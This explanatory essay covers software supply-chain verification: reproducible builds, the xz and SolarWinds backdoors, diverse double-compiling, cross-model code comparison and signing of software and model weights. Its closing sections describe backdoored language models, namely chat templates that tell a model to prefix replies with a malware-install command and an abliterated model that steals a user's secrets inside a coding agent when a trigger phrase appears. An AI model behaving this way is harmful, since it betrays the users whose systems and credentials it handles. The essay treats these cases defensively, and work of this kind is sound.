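In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) used the Nix package collection to test whether reproducible builds can work for very large collections of software, which many engineers have doubted. They carried out 709,816 package builds from 17 snapshots of the collection, dated July 2017 to April 2023, and compared the results with the binaries that the project's own machines had made up to seven years earlier. This is a harder test than building twice on one machine in one afternoon, which could miss differences that appear only when the year or the hardware changes.

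More than 99% of the packages still compiled. The share that came out identical was between 69% and 91% and trended upward, apart from a sharp drop in 2020. An update to pip, a tool for installing Python packages, caused that drop, and for a while only 6% of the Python packages were reproducible.

To find embedded build dates, the researchers searched the differences for "2024", since all the rebuilds ran that year and none of the originals had. About 15% of the unreproducible packages they analyzed contained a build date. Their four automatic searches together explained only about a fifth of the failures. Most of the rest probably have harmless causes too, though Levsen's list of causes ends with the remark that there might be backdoors among them.

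Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) later extended their study to 29 snapshots and 1.32 million builds in *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*. The share of packages that rebuilt identically rose from 35% in 2015 to 93% in 2024. In the last snapshot, 70% of the unreproducible packages were written in Haskell, whose compiler does not, by default, produce the same output every time. Newer versions of the compiler have an option that fixes this.

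Debian does slightly better. Its rebuilding service tries to reproduce the packages that Debian distributes. In May 2026 Levsen reported that the service had matched 97.2% of the packages specific to ordinary 64-bit PCs in the release then in preparation, and 95.6% of those in the current stable release. The rate for the stable release's security updates was lower, at 82.7%, but only 15 source packages had failed. A separate test by Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates much of this work, varies the build conditions and gives 95.4% for the release in preparation.

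Debian has also begun to enforce reproducibility. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that new packages must be reproducible to enter the next release, and that packages already in it must not become less reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

These percentages don't measure how safe a system is. Levsen showed that all but 60 of the 2,268 packages installed on one computer were reproducible, but an attacker needs to compromise only one package and could choose one of those 60.

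Rates can be much lower elsewhere. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes a study by Jens Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. Python itself is probably not the cause, since 98% of the Python packages in the Nix collection were reproducible in April 2023. Dietrich and colleagues also wrote a program that ignores differences they consider irrelevant, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source. Ignoring these differences makes rebuilding more useful in practice, but people who rely on it must also trust the rules about which differences matter.

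A build that is reproducible today may not stay that way. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) retested 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. Only 83% could still be built, and most of the failures occurred because a dependency had disappeared. Of the versions that could be built, 94% still matched, so about 78% of the total passed again.

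### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was investigating why ssh, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, had become half a second slower on some test systems. He traced the delay to xz, a widely used compression tool, and found a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on affected machines. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan had spent three years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer and then published two tampered releases.

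Like many projects, xz published its source in two forms. The *repository*, where reviewers normally look, holds the history of every change. The *release tarball* is an archive that a maintainer packs for distributions to build from, often with extra files such as ready-made configuration scripts. Jia Tan split the backdoor between them. The malicious machine code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files. The instructions for extracting it and adding it to the xz library were only in the tarball, in a script that helps prepare the build. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) points out that a direct change to the C code would have been obvious.

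Rebuilding from the tarball would not have revealed the backdoor, because every honest rebuilder whose system met the backdoor's conditions would have run the same script and obtained the same backdoored library. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), an early analysis of the attack, makes this point and indicates how many other packages were exposed. Of roughly 61 Debian packages it examined, all important to internet-facing servers, only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository.

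The tarball and the repository often differ for good reasons, so comparing them directly may not reveal tampering. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) suggests comparing the binaries built from each instead. If the extra files in the tarball are only a convenience, the two binaries should be the same.

Malka tried this on NixOS. The two libraries were identical both with a clean version of xz and with the backdoored one. The malicious script targeted Debian and Fedora, and it did nothing on NixOS because the conditions it checked for were missing. When Malka set one of the variables the script looked for, the libraries no longer matched. The one from the tarball was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained a function known from other reports on the backdoor.

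So the check would not have raised an alarm on NixOS as it was, and Malka admits in a footnote that the title is "a little bit catchy". However, the NixOS binaries did not contain the backdoor. The experiment suggests that the same comparison would have exposed it on Debian or Fedora, provided that xz built reproducibly there and someone had run the comparison.

The method also works only if the two forms of the source differ. If Jia Tan had put the script in the repository as well, both builds would have contained the backdoor and matched. Reviewers might have found the script there, but no one had noticed the disguised test files already in the repository.

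Some projects, such as the database PostgreSQL, make their tarballs reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate them from the repository. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, Josefsson (2025) argues that auditors' time is better spent on the source than on the many generated files in tarballs. Malka agrees that reproducible tarballs are good practice but expects them to spread slowly, because each project's maintainers have to do the work.

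### What a match proves

When several rebuilders produce the same binary as the published one, they have good evidence that it came from this source and these tools. That rules out, for example, a distributor who adds a backdoor while compiling, or a break-in at the distributor's build machine. A match does not show that the source is harmless. Levsen notes that insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly.

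The check also depends on the tools used for the rebuild. The Nix studies rebuilt only the package itself, using a compiler and libraries downloaded ready-made from the project's own store of binaries. A corrupted compiler in that store could therefore have corrupted the original and the rebuild in the same way. Rebuilding the tools as well is much harder. Malka and colleagues calculated that if every dependency also had to compile from source, 18 of their 29 snapshots would lose more than a third of their packages on average, although retrying failed builds would prevent about half of the losses.

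Even rebuilding all the tools does not reveal tampering if everyone starts from the same bad binaries. Rebuilders who started with the tampered `strip` utility from Malka and colleagues would all get the same infected programs, with matching hashes.

Rebuilding still greatly changes what users have to trust. Without it, they depend on one builder's honesty and on the security of that builder's machines. If independent rebuilders reproduce the binary, a clean audit of the source also applies to the binary, as long as the tools the builders share haven't been tampered with. Users then depend on the source, on those tools, and on the rebuilders not having been compromised together.

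Rebuilders who use different compilers to avoid relying on the same tools usually can't detect an attack by comparing hashes. Even compilers that haven't been tampered with normally translate the same program into different instructions, so a mismatch could come from an attack or from an ordinary difference between compilers.

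## Checking with a second compiler or starting from a tiny readable program

If two compilers haven't been tampered with, the different binaries they make from the same source should still behave the same way when they run. When that source is a compiler's, both binaries are compilers too, and anyone can compare their output bit for bit. This is the idea behind *diverse double-compiling*, which Henry Spencer suggested in a short online post in 1998 and David Wheeler worked out in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation.

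### Compiling the compiler twice

Suppose someone has a suspect compiler binary A, the source code that A supposedly came from, and a second compiler T for the same language. The procedure that Wheeler describes has four steps:

1. Compile A's source with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, something in the build varies, and the later comparison can't succeed either.
2. Compile A's source with T. The result, B, should behave like A, although it will normally contain different instructions because a different compiler wrote it.
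3. Compile A's source again, this time with B.
4. Compare the final binary with A, bit for bit.

A never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it has no chance to insert anything into the final binary.

To see why this works, imagine that binaries are short lines of text. According to its source code, the suspect compiler, Ash, translates programs faithfully and writes the result in capitals. The second compiler, Birch, also translates faithfully but writes in lower case. A corrupted binary of Ash contains an extra sentence, which it copies into the output whenever it compiles Ash's source.

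| | Both compilers honest | Only Ash corrupted | Both corrupted in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash binary under test | TRANSLATE. USE CAPITALS. | TRANSLATE. USE CAPITALS. COPY ME INTO ASH. | TRANSLATE. USE CAPITALS. COPY ME INTO ASH. |
| Ash compiles its own source | Identical to the binary under test | Identical to the binary under test | Identical to the binary under test |
| Birch compiles Ash's source | translate. use capitals. | translate. use capitals. | translate. use capitals. copy me into ash. |
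| That result compiles Ash's source | TRANSLATE. USE CAPITALS. | TRANSLATE. USE CAPITALS. COPY ME INTO ASH. |
| Comparison | Match | Mismatch, which exposes the attack | Match, which misses the attack |

The lower-case line looks nothing like Ash, but it follows the same instructions, so it writes in capitals when it runs. The corrupted Ash passes the test of compiling itself, and only the check that uses Birch exposes the corruption.

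The binaries would also differ if Birch had the backdoor and Ash did not, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which compiler is at fault.

Developers often build a compiler with an older version of it or with a different compiler. The dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* extends the method to this case. The trusted compiler, T, compiles the older compiler's source, and the resulting compiler then compiles the suspect compiler's source. Reviewers then have two sources to read, though these are often very similar.

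### What a match establishes

The method depends on several assumptions. T must support every language feature that A's source uses, including nonstandard extensions. The compiler that the source describes must be deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output for the same input. Settings that affect the output, such as compiler options and sometimes folder names, must be the same as when A was first built. T and the computer it runs on must not have hidden behavior that would change the result in the same way as a backdoor in A.

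In his dissertation, Wheeler states these assumptions in formal logic and uses an automated theorem prover to derive their consequences. If the final binary is identical to A, A corresponds to its source. Honest compilers that meet the assumptions always produce a match, so a mismatch means at least one assumption is false.

As with reproducible builds, a match does not show that the source is harmless. It also covers only one binary, so Wheeler suggests that testers publish the hash of the binary that passed. An attacker might put the backdoor openly into the source of version 2, let it copy itself into the binary of version 3, and delete it from version 3's source. Testing only version 1 would miss this, so the safest course is to repeat the test for every release.

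The assumption about T's hidden behavior is the hardest to establish, and logic alone cannot establish it. Wheeler compares a pass to proof in a court of law, which can be as strong as the evidence that T is independent. The formula for a clean inspection applies here if the detection rate d is one minus the chance that T has a matching backdoor, given that A has one. Suppose A has a 1% chance of being corrupted. If T would match it in 1 of 100 such cases, a pass lowers the chance of corruption to about 1 in 10,000. If anyone able to corrupt A would also have corrupted T half the time, a pass lowers it only to about 1 in 200.

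### Why the second compiler can have flaws

T only needs to be able to compile A's source. It can be slow and run on a different kind of processor. A bug in T matters only if it affects that source, and then it will probably cause a mismatch, which wastes the tester's time but doesn't hide an attack. T can even have its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't act on A's source the way A's backdoor does.

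Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs, which might seem to undermine checking with a second compiler. Wheeler replies that those programs shared honest mistakes, and that nobody writes a self-copying backdoor by mistake. The programs also had to agree on a million test inputs, whereas the two compilers only have to handle one piece of source code correctly. Wheeler concedes that the test would miss an error if both compilers mistranslated that code in the same way. His answer still seems good, because the test is meant to find deliberate tampering.

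An attacker could still corrupt both compilers. Testers can make this harder by choosing a T from a different organization, or one older than A and so unlikely to contain code that targets it. Wheeler recommends getting an old compiler from its original disks, since an attacker could have tampered with a copy on the internet. Testers can also run T on a different operating system or processor, or rename variables and reorder statements in the copy of A's source they give it, so that the source is less likely to set off a hidden trigger. If they repeat the test with another compiler, the attacker has to corrupt that one too.

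Using T as a separate check on A means that an attacker has to corrupt both. If a person who trusts T instead used it to build every new version of A and skipped the comparison, anyone who later corrupted T would also control A.

### Wheeler's trials

Wheeler first tried the method on the Tiny C Compiler (TinyCC), using GCC, the most widely used free C compiler, as T. The binaries differed for two reasons, neither of them malicious. TinyCC had a bug that made it choose longer instructions than necessary. It also stored a ten-byte number in twelve bytes without setting the last two, so the binary included whatever was already in memory there. After Wheeler worked around both problems, the binaries were identical. The test can therefore catch a one-byte difference, but its users will have to investigate many innocent differences.

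Because the trial did not involve an attack, the dissertation also used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one honest and one with a backdoor. Both could reproduce themselves from the same clean source. The output of diverse double-compiling matched the honest compiler but not the corrupted one, whose extra code clearly checked for a login program.

The largest trial was on GCC, with Intel's commercial compiler as the second compiler. Wheeler had hoped to test the GCC binary that came with Fedora, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was made. He built his own binary of GCC 3.0.4 instead, an old version that Intel's compiler could handle. At first, the binary regenerated using Intel's compiler didn't match his, because GCC's build process copied one library from an earlier stage when it was supposed to recompile everything with the new compiler. The result was a mixture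 of two compilers' work. After Wheeler corrected this, the two binaries matched bit for bit.

The GCC trial shows that the method can handle a large industrial compiler. But Wheeler tested a copy that he had just made, so the trial doesn't show that the copies in use at the time were clean.

### When both sides use the same corrupted tool

Wheeler's test did not cover the assembler and linker, which turn GCC's output into a finished program. If the same corrupted assembler had processed both binaries, it could have added the same code to each, and they would still have matched.

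The tampered strip utility exploits this gap. Malka and colleagues point out that diverse double-compiling replaces the compiler but not strip, so the hidden code appears on both sides of the comparison and the two still match. In the toy case, this would be like a printing program that added COPY ME to every line of text, no matter who wrote the line.

Wheeler's proposed remedy is to treat all the software on the machine as the "compiler" under test and rebuild it in a separate, trusted environment. This is sound in principle, but it takes much more work, and the tester still needs a trusted environment to start from.

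### Growing a system from 357 bytes

Distributions start their builds from ready-made binaries, called the bootstrap seed, which they used to take for granted. The Bootstrappable Builds project, which began in 2016, tries to make the seed small enough for people to read.

Guix, a Linux distribution from the GNU free-software project, has gone furthest. Its seed once contained about 250 megabytes of binaries, including a C compiler, which was far too much for anyone to examine. Guix first cut this by about half, then to about 60 megabytes. In 2023, *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that more than 22,000 packages now traced back to a 357-byte program.

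The program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the corresponding bytes. One line of its own source is the digits 58 followed by a comment describing the instruction, which gets the number of arguments. Hex0 ignores the comment and writes one byte. Guix counts the binary as source code because each of its bytes appears in the text file as two digits. A careful person could check all 714 digits by hand.

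Larger tools then follow in stages:

1. Hex0 builds a series of slightly more capable tools, ending with M2-Planet, which can compile simple C programs.
2. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme written in about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes comes with a C compiler written in Scheme.
3. This C compiler builds a modified version of TinyCC.
4. TinyCC builds GCC 2.95.3, a very old version, which helps to build newer ones.

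The chain has to go through old software because modern tools depend on so much else. Since 2013, for example, building GCC has required a compiler for C++, a larger language than C. Unlike the NixOS seed, the chain has no ready-made copy of strip for an attacker to replace.

### A second compiler made for the purpose

Bootstrapping can also produce the trusted compiler, T, that diverse double-compiling needs. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022) did this in *Debootstrapping without Archeology* for OCaml, whose official compiler is written in OCaml and ships with a prebuilt binary of itself.

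Camlboot consists of an interpreter for OCaml, written in a small subset of the language, and a compiler for that subset, written in Scheme. The interpreter runs the official compiler's source code directly, so the official compiler can compile itself without the ready-made binary. The interpreter can omit OCaml's elaborate type checking because it doesn't affect how a correct program runs. The final version of Camlboot took about two months of one person's work.

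Running the official OCaml compiler through Camlboot takes 27,500 times as long as running the compiled version, but the whole process finishes in under four hours. Courant and colleagues used Camlboot to check the ready-made binary of OCaml 4.07, and the binaries matched. Unlike Wheeler's GCC trial, this test covered a binary that people already relied on.

Courant and colleagues say they proved the absence of a trusting-trust attack. The proof still depends on Wheeler's assumptions and on whatever C compiler they used, since the program that runs Camlboot's output is written in C. But the work took encouragingly little effort, and language models may reduce that further, since Anthropic's model Claude has already written a C compiler. A skeptic would then have to ask whether to trust the model.

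### What stays unexamined

Besides the 357-byte hex0 seed, Guix needs a ready-made 25-megabyte binary of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, to run the early part of the build. A corrupted copy of Guile could presumably interfere with everything it builds. Guix is trying to replace Guile in this role.

The build also runs on a Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which reads and writes every file involved. A tampered kernel could show an auditor a clean copy of hex0 and run a different one. Guix's developers list the kernel among their unsolved problems. The processor beneath it is harder to check, because nobody has a way to compare two chips that is as simple as comparing the bits of two files. Running the same bootstrap on computers from different manufacturers would help, because an attacker would have to corrupt all of them.

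The chain replaces binaries that nobody can read with old versions of GCC and other tools whose source somebody could read. If nobody reads that source, a backdoor in it will get through, as the one in xz did. Guix's announcement describes the trusting-trust attack as merely a symptom of an incomplete bootstrap. This is roughly right for compilers and build tools, but it leaves out the kernel and the hardware.

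### Comparing code from several models

Diverse double-compiling works because a compiler's source code determines exactly what its output should be. A person who doubts a language model could likewise consult a second one, but the comparison would be approximate. A request in English, such as "write a login page", allows many acceptable programs, and two trustworthy models will almost never write the same one.

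*Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) proposes such a comparison. Several models each write a program for the same request. Each model then scores the programs the others wrote by calculating how likely it would have been to write each successive fragment. The score is the average surprisal per fragment, which is higher for less likely text, and the user takes the program with the lowest score. If one model has a backdoor, the others should assign a low probability to the code it inserts.

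McDanel says this works only if the models have different origins, so that they don't share a hidden flaw, and the malicious part is a fairly large share of the program. As an invented example of why size matters, suppose a program has 1,000 fragments with an average surprise of 0.5. A backdoor that replaces ten of them with fragments scoring 8 raises the average by only 0.075, to 0.575, and two programs without backdoors could easily differ by more than that. A backdoor of 300 such fragments would raise the average to 2.75, which would stand out.

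Real backdoors can be very small. Braz and colleagues planted a password flaw, the use of the weak algorithm MD5, that can come down to the name of one function. The other models might not even score it as unusual, because much public code uses MD5. The score measures how ordinary the code is, and insecure code is often ordinary. A backdoor that works by leaving out a check adds no unusual fragments. McDanel reports no experiment, so the paper doesn't show how many backdoors the method would catch.

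Other ways of comparing models may work better, such as asking one to review another's code or running several programs on the same inputs. All of them still require models that don't fail in the same way.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions with four options each, this happened 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

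*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

Some wrong answers would tempt even people who had never met, so these comparisons with random guessing probably exaggerate the connection between models.

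Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared pairs of model-written programs. In 65.9% of the pairs, both programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The share rose to 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results only from 88% to 91%.

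Many of the missile-defense programs that Ron and colleagues collected made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in code from several companies' models and in all three programming languages. The researchers could compare failures for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. But 27 of the 48 programs did not fail in a million cases.

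It is unclear whether better models will be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had failures less like those of the other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and all their models date from 2025 or earlier, so neither result is a safe guide to the newest models.

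### Choosing a different model or a better one

Using a model from another family is the obvious way to get a more independent check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps. Their setup had pairs of models judge the same claims, and they measured how often both accepted a false one. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both are fooled is:

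**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, whereas halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The correlations in this example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal states. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method of reading the internal states, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for pairs from the same family. A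 more accurate checker therefore seems to help more than one from a different family. Adding more checkers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Some shared errors are detectable even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues also asked models about opposite claims, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But this check misses the error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

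All these studies measure honest mistakes. Wheeler's answer to Knight and Leveson applies only in part to planted backdoors in models. Two companies' models are unlikely to acquire the same backdoor by accident, but a model that reviews another model's code has to recognize the flaw itself, whereas in diverse double-compiling the comparison of bits reveals the backdoor without T having to recognize it. An attacker can therefore choose a flaw that most models overlook, without touching the second model. Models that learn from the same public web pages might also pick up the same poisoned text, which would give them a common backdoor.

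Users can seldom tell how much two models have in common. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about a fifth of the test. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Anyone who compared the two models' answers to find mistakes would have missed almost all of these shared errors.

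## Signed records of how software and models were made

Rebuilding and diverse double-compiling check an artifact by making it again, which takes time and often considerable skill. It is much easier to ask the maker for a record of how they made it, called the artifact's *provenance*. The record's value depends on its author's honesty, but a signature shows who the author was and that nobody has altered the record since.

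### From the build to the user's check

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and signs with it. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to produce one. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes the usual shortcut of hashing the file and signing only the short hash.

Suppose a project called Lantern releases a new version through a hosted build service, and Dana wants to install it.

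1. The service fetches the source from Lantern's repository and notes the exact version, 4f2a.
2. It runs Lantern's release script and notes the script's name and the tools it used.
3. It hashes the finished binary, gets 9be0, and adds that to the record.
4. It signs the record with a private key that Lantern's own developers can't reach.
5. Dana's installer downloads the binary and the record. It confirms that the binary's hash is 9be0 and checks the signature against the service's public key.
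6. The installer compares the record with Dana's *policy*, which accepts Lantern only if this service built it from the official repository with the official script.

The last step is easy to overlook, but the others achieve little without it. An attacker could copy Lantern's source into another repository, add a backdoor, and have the same service build it. The service would sign an accurate record, and the binary would fail only the policy check, because the record lists the wrong repository.

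Checking a record changes the prior chance of harm, p, but not the detection rate, d, because it does not inspect the binary. Suppose 5% of the copies of Lantern in circulation are malicious fakes and 0.1% of the project's genuine releases are harmful. An unchecked copy then has about a 5.1% chance of being harmful. Confirming that it is genuine lowers this to 0.1%, and further signature checks cannot lower it more.

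### in-toto and the SLSA levels

Several parties often work on software before its release, and the in-toto framework covers the whole sequence of steps. A project's owner signs a *layout*, which lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a statement giving the hashes of its input and output files. The user's software checks that the right people signed and that the files leaving one step are the files entering the next.

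If someone swaps the source code on its way from the reviewer to the builder, the hashes they recorded won't match. This protects users from outsiders and from insiders who interfere with someone else's step. It doesn't protect them from an authorized builder who adds a backdoor while compiling, because the builder's statement will correctly give the hash of the backdoored binary. A layout can require several builders to report the same hash, but that works only if the build is reproducible.

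SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades build records by how hard they are to forge. Its *Build* guide sets out four levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it takes to forge the record | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | There may be no record | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of who built the package, how, and from what source, possibly unsigned or incomplete | Writing a false one | Honest mistakes, such as building from a version that isn't in the official repository |
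| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one | Changes after the build, and people with a job or legal standing to lose |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing keys away from the project's build steps | Exploiting a flaw that is beyond most attackers | Tampering during the build by insiders, other customers or someone with stolen credentials |

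These levels grade the build process, not what the program does, so someone who writes malicious software and builds it on a level 3 service still gets a level 3 record.

### Sigstore's public log

Ordinary signing depends on private keys that developers can lose or have stolen. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, avoids long-lived keys. A developer logs in through an existing account, such as a GitHub or Google account, and the signing program creates a pair of keys in memory. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the account. The developer signs the file, and the signature goes into a public log. Automated build services can log in and sign in the same way.

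If anyone changes or removes an entry in the log, others can detect it. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Rekor* compares the log to a bulletin board where anyone can post and nobody can take a post down. A second log holds the certificates, and signature checkers must reject any certificate that isn't in it. As a result, a thief who takes over a developer's account can still sign files in the developer's name but can't do it secretly.

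A transparency log helps only if somebody monitors it. Sigstore's *Security model* relies on users to look for certificates that misuse their identities. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a monitoring tool that can alert maintainers to releases they didn't make. The alert comes after the malicious release is published, so monitoring can shorten an attack but not prevent it.

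According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a signature shows that the signer logged in as a particular identity at a particular time, but not that the signer was the account's rightful owner or that the software is any good.

Users also have to trust Sigstore itself. An attacker who took over its certificate authority could sign as anyone, although this would be visible in the logs and the administrators could revoke the authority's certificate. Five people from different companies and universities hold the root keys needed to revoke it. If an attacker controlled those keys, monitors might notice, but the administrators could not recover.

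### The SolarWinds compromise

In 2020 attackers put a backdoor into Orion, a program from the company SolarWinds that many organizations used to manage their networks. Pearce, in *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, dates the first backdoored updates to March of that year. The security company FireEye exposed them on December 13. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*.

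CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyzes the program that the attackers had installed on the server that built Orion. The program checked for a running build every second. When it found Orion being compiled, it replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. Before replacing the file, it checked that the file was the version it expected, because a failed build would have led developers to look for the cause. The inserted code also turned off compiler warnings around itself.

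SolarWinds signed the compromised DLL with its usual certificate. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* points out that the signature helped the backdoor run privileged actions and avoid attention.

The signature was *authentic*, since SolarWinds had signed the file. Customers also wrongly took it to mean that the file was what SolarWinds' developers had written. Nobody at the company had to lie for this to happen. Cryptography can establish who signed a file, but not whether the signer was honest or whether the signer's machines were doing what the signer believed, which are questions about the system that produced the file.

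A detailed build record would not have helped if the same server had written it. The record would have listed the right source version, the right compiler and the correct hash of the binary, even though the compiler had read a different file. A level 3 service would have been harder to attack this way. CrowdStrike found that the malicious program restarted whenever the server did, so a service that ran every build on a fresh machine would have removed it each time, unless the attackers had broken into the service itself. If Orion's build was reproducible, rebuilding it on a clean machine would also have produced a binary that did not match the released one.

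### Valid records for malicious packages

Two attacks in 2026 got past build records that are much more informative than SolarWinds' signature. On May 11, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries with millions of weekly downloads. The malicious versions carried valid level 3 records, according to Kurmi (2026), of the security company that detected the attack.

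SLSA (2026) explains how this happened. The attackers proposed a change to the project, and an automated job ran their code. The code put tampered files in a store of downloaded packages that TanStack's real release job later used. From inside that job, the attackers took a login token and published 84 malicious packages under TanStack's name. The records pointed to the correct repository and release script, so a policy like Dana's would have accepted all 84 packages. Level 3 is supposed to stop one job from influencing another, but the shared store allowed it, so the service seems to have provided less protection than its label implied.

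On June 1, an attacker compromised at least 32 packages from Red Hat, a large software company. Unit 42, a security research group, traced the attack to a stolen employee account, which the attacker used to add malicious source code without review. The build service built that code and accurately recorded doing so. Dana might have caught this attack with a stricter policy that required source from the reviewed main branch, because the malicious code was in orphan commits, which are detached from a project's normal history.

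### Signing a model's weights

A model's weights are stored in files, so their maker can sign them like any other software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for doing this. The maker lists the hash of every file in the release, such as the weights, the settings and any datasets, and signs the list. Changing a single weight changes that file's hash, so the check fails.

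NVIDIA signs the models in its catalog this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking the signature at download is still a manual step. Presumably many users skip it.

A valid signature shows that the file is the one its maker released. Google (2025) says that signing lets every user trust the model, assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy. That is a large assumption, and the SolarWinds attack shows what can happen when such an assumption is false. If someone tampered with the training data without the maker's knowledge, the maker would still sign the resulting weights.

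A signature also covers only the files on the list. Many models come with a chat template, a short script that arranges the user's messages before the model processes them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses unsigned files like this and leaves the signed weights unchanged. Signing the whole release prevents the attack, but according to the paper, few open model collections do so.

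Attackers already put malicious instructions in model templates. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a scan of 3.27 million public model repositories found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two had templates with instructions for the model to begin every reply with a command to install malware. Their uploader could have signed the complete files, and the signatures would have been valid.

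### The compressed copy that people run

Many people who run models on their own computers use a *quantized* copy instead of the file that the maker signed. Quantizing stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits in less memory. Someone other than the maker usually does the conversion, and the new file doesn't match the maker's signature.

Whoever converts a signed model can sign the new file too. But *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can put an equally valid signature on a backdoored copy. Users could rule this out by repeating the conversion from the signed original and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantized models, and none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it with confidence. Nineteen named the version of the conversion program,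 but none recorded the compiler or its settings.

Often, little information was missing. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories, and the published description was enough for only one. When they added a compiler setting for arithmetic and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched on ordinary PC processors. This is encouraging, because converters could easily publish both details.

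They also had to use each publisher's own calibration file, a set of statistics that guides the rounding. When they recomputed one from the same text, it differed slightly and changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A record would have to include the calibration file's hash, and that still wouldn't show that the file was harmless.

### Backdoors in modified open models

In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (October 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to a demonstration by the company ProjectDiscovery. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and upload the result. One popular alteration, called abliteration, removes a model's ability to refuse requests, and people download these versions without knowing what else has changed.

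ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by Prince Chaddha, reports that putting a backdoor into a small open model cost less than $50. Chaddha then ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model stole passwords and keys from the user's project in all 50 tests that included a secret phrase, and did its job correctly in all 50 tests without the phrase.

Signatures solve the impersonation part of this problem. If someone passes off the altered model as the original, or swaps the file on a download site, a user who checks the original maker's signature will find out. But people who download an abliterated model want an altered file, so they already know it won't match the original maker's signature. A signature from whoever altered it would confirm which account it came from, but that account may be anonymous.

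Downloading the signed original and altering it oneself is safer. The user then no longer has to trust the stranger, but still has to trust the original maker.

### Recording which model wrote the code

Some coding agents label each change with the name of the model that wrote it, but anyone can delete or forge the label. The company that runs the model could provide a more reliable record by signing a statement that contains the model's version and a hash of its output, though the hash would no longer match once a programmer edited the code.

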